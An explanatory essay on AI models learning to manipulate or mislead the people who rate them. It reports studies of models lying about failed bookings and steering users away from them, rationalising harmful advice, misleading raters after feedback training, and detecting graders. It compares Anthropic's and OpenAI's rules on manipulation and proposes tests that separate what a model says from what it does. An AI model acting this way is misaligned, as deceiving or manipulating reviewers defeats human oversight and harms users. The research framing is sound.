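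The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to stop the model from encouraging users' harmful wishes. They did improve its results on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests had often failed to detect the problem even without the extra examples.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the flight-booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies, but the remaining examples still rewarded the model for hiding its failure in other ways.

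When the researchers let a trained model write down its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. This looks like the relabelling that Byrnes predicts, though it came from a small model after a little training, not from a superior understanding of people. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its answer.

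Language models acting as judges could usually recognise the harm when a chatbot encouraged violence or drug use. They were less reliable when the chatbot left out a drawback or gently steered a user away from a booking. Models may therefore recognise crude manipulation but have trouble with the subtle kind, which an AI would be more likely to use on a careful reviewer.

Real raters are vulnerable too. In a 2024 study by Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and programming questions. Paid raters have one advantage over users, because the model usually has no information about them as individuals. It can learn tricks that work on most raters, but can't easily tailor them to one person. Dana lacks this protection because she reviews the same AI's work again and again.

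Newer models also seem to track who is judging them. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of this inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. An AI needs some model of Dana before it can work out how to change her, though having that model isn't itself manipulation.

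### What developers' written rules allow

Besides collecting ratings, developers write down how they want their models to behave. A written rule can exclude a concept of approval that is consistent with the ratings.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only through legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant, but prohibits bribing people to believe something or exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

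These rules cover several of the ways an AI could mislead Dana with words. They forbid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, so Claude shouldn't report three successful pilot studies and hide the seven failures. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could greatly affect society. This partly addresses Byrnes's worry about drifting norms.

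The rules are less clear about coffee and antidepressants. The constitution defines manipulation as influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and its examples of good and bad influence don't include drugs, devices or sleep. The rewiring clearly falls under the definition. Coffee also bypasses Dana's reason, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether it is "illegitimate", a term the definition doesn't explain. If Claude may change beliefs only by giving people evidence and arguments, it shouldn't offer Dana coffee to change her verdict, but it could presumably order a cup she had asked for.

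The constitution's definition of deception comes closer to settling which concept in the table applies. It covers false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening, which rules out relying on what Dana agrees to after the AI has fooled her. But the definition of manipulation has no consent clause, and neither definition specifies whether to ask Dana with her implant on or off.

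Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic wrote it for its main, generally available models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda", but still give critical feedback when appropriate.

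OpenAI's wording is about the AI's aim, unlike Anthropic's definition of manipulation, which is about the means it uses. A ban on having an agenda would let an AI offer Dana coffee because she looks tired, but not time the coffee to raise its scores. The ban applies less clearly to a confident tone that training has reinforced without the AI planning anything. The principle covers a model's behavior in conversation and doesn't mention physical influences. That is understandable for a chatbot, but an AI that manages Dana's calendar or her implant settings would need a rule for those too.

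### Testing which concept a model has

Researchers could ask a model about cases where the three concepts disagree. The rewiring alone would tell them little, because two of the concepts rule it out, so the implant is a more useful case. If the model approves of turning it up because a contented Dana agrees, it is relying on what she endorses beforehand. If it would ask her with the implant switched off, it is relying on something closer to an unaltered Dana's judgment. The researchers could then change one detail at a time, such as who proposes the treatment or whether she is depressed, and see which changes affect the answer.

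The answers would show which concept the model can describe, but not necessarily which one it acts on. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. A model that recognised questions about Dana's implant as a test might likewise give the answer it thought the researchers wanted.

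A useful test would give the same model a simulated job in which it could adjust the implant before a review. Researchers could train one copy on documents claiming that its reward depends on the scores Dana gives after the adjustment, and another on documents claiming that its reward depends on what she thinks of the adjustment when the implant is off. If both copies condemned the adjustment in conversation but only the first made it on the job, the model could identify where people draw the line but would cross it whenever it predicted a higher reward for doing so.
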